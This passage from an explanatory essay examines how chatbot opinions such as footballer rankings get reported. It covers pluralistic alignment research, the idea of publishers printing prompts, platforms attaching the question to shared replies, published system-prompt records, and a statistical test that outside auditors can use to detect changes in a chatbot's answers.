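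Sorensen and colleagues also reported early evidence that standard alignment training can make the distribution of a model's answers less like that of human populations. This training rewards the answers that raters prefer, which tends to concentrate probability on a few responses. It may therefore hinder a developer who also wants the model to reproduce a range of opinion.

In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Feng and colleagues tried to add missing perspectives from outside the main model. They trained smaller models on text from different communities and had the main model draw on them. The main model could summarise the smaller models' comments to present a range of views, choose one to match the user's request, or combine their probabilities to approximate the views of a population. For a question about ranking footballers, the smaller models might be trained on text from fans in Argentina,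 Brazil and Portugal. Somebody would still have to choose the communities and decide how much weight to give each group of fans, instead of deciding how to weight the players.

OpenAI has also asked members of the public about model behaviour on which people may disagree. In an exercise it described in August 2025, it showed participants prompts, each with four candidate responses. Three reflected different realistic opinions about how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the responses and explained their choices.

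The same method could show which of the five ways of answering a ranking question users prefer. It would not show how each affects someone who sees only a quoted sentence, because every participant reads the whole response. Companies mostly collect feedback from the people who ask for an answer, whose interests differ from those of people who later read it in a headline.

### What publishers and platforms could do

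A chatbot can put the criterion next to the name, but an editor can still remove it. Publishers could commit to printing the prompt and linking to the full answer whenever they report a chatbot's opinion. Readers of the story about Jesus would then have seen that the user supplied most of the words Grok affirmed.

The EU's AI Act contains a related but weaker duty in Article 50, which requires publishers to disclose that AI generated a text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Readers of a headline that begins "AI says" already know that AI was involved, but they don't see the question or the rest of the answer. The duty also may not apply to rankings of footballers, which may not count as a matter of public interest.

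Printing the prompt is also becoming less informative. Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 Spec has a new section on how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. Under this guidance, as Mowshowitz describes it, the model should work such information in silently or naturally where possible. Two people could then type the same question about footballers and get different answers because one had spent months discussing Argentina's team.

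OpenAI's default of objectivity should limit this, since the model isn't supposed to adopt a viewpoint based on a guess about what the user prefers. But a memory might still affect which criteria the chatbot uses. A reporter who wants a fair sample should start a new chat with memory and custom instructions turned off, and say so in the report.

Platforms are better placed than publishers to keep the question attached to the answer. When a user shares a chatbot's reply, the platform could generate an image showing the question, the product and version, the date, and the whole reply if it is short. A link to the conversation would help people check the reply, but it isn't enough alone because people often share links without opening them. Users would need to be able to hide private details, and the image would need to show where they had done so.

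People could still take their own screenshots or retype one line, but these options would make the complete version the easiest one to share. That probably matters more, because most people who leave out the question aren't trying to deceive anyone. On X, where the question and Grok's answer are already public, the platform could keep a record of replies it deletes so people don't have to rely on screenshots.

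Companies could also publish a dated record of system prompts. In 2025, Willison suggested that xAI update its public collection automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt, because the manual process had failed. A reader of an old headline about Grok could then look up which instructions it had on the day in question.

Outsiders can detect some changes even if a company publishes nothing. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test for this purpose. An auditor asks a chatbot the same questions several times at two different dates. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averages the numbers for each date, and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers between the dates many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the test counts it as a change.

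The researchers simulated changes by giving models different system prompts. In a test with prompts that added religious views, the method detected 73 of 77 changes in GPT-4o and raised one false alarm in 23 unchanged cases. With a real Grok 4 prompt, it classified all 50 cases correctly, 37 with a change and 13 without. The method detects whether answers have changed, not whether they have become more biased, so a harmless update to a chatbot's tone might also trigger it.

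For a ranking question, an auditor can count how often the chatbot gives each name. Suppose it names Messi in 60 of 100 fresh chats one month and 40 of 100 the next. Chance would rarely produce a drop that large. A drop from 60 to 50 could easily be chance, so the auditor would need several hundred answers each month to detect it reliably. A fan site could collect that many, and a story that ChatGPT now picks Messi less often than it did in May would then have better evidence behind it than most reports of AI opinions.
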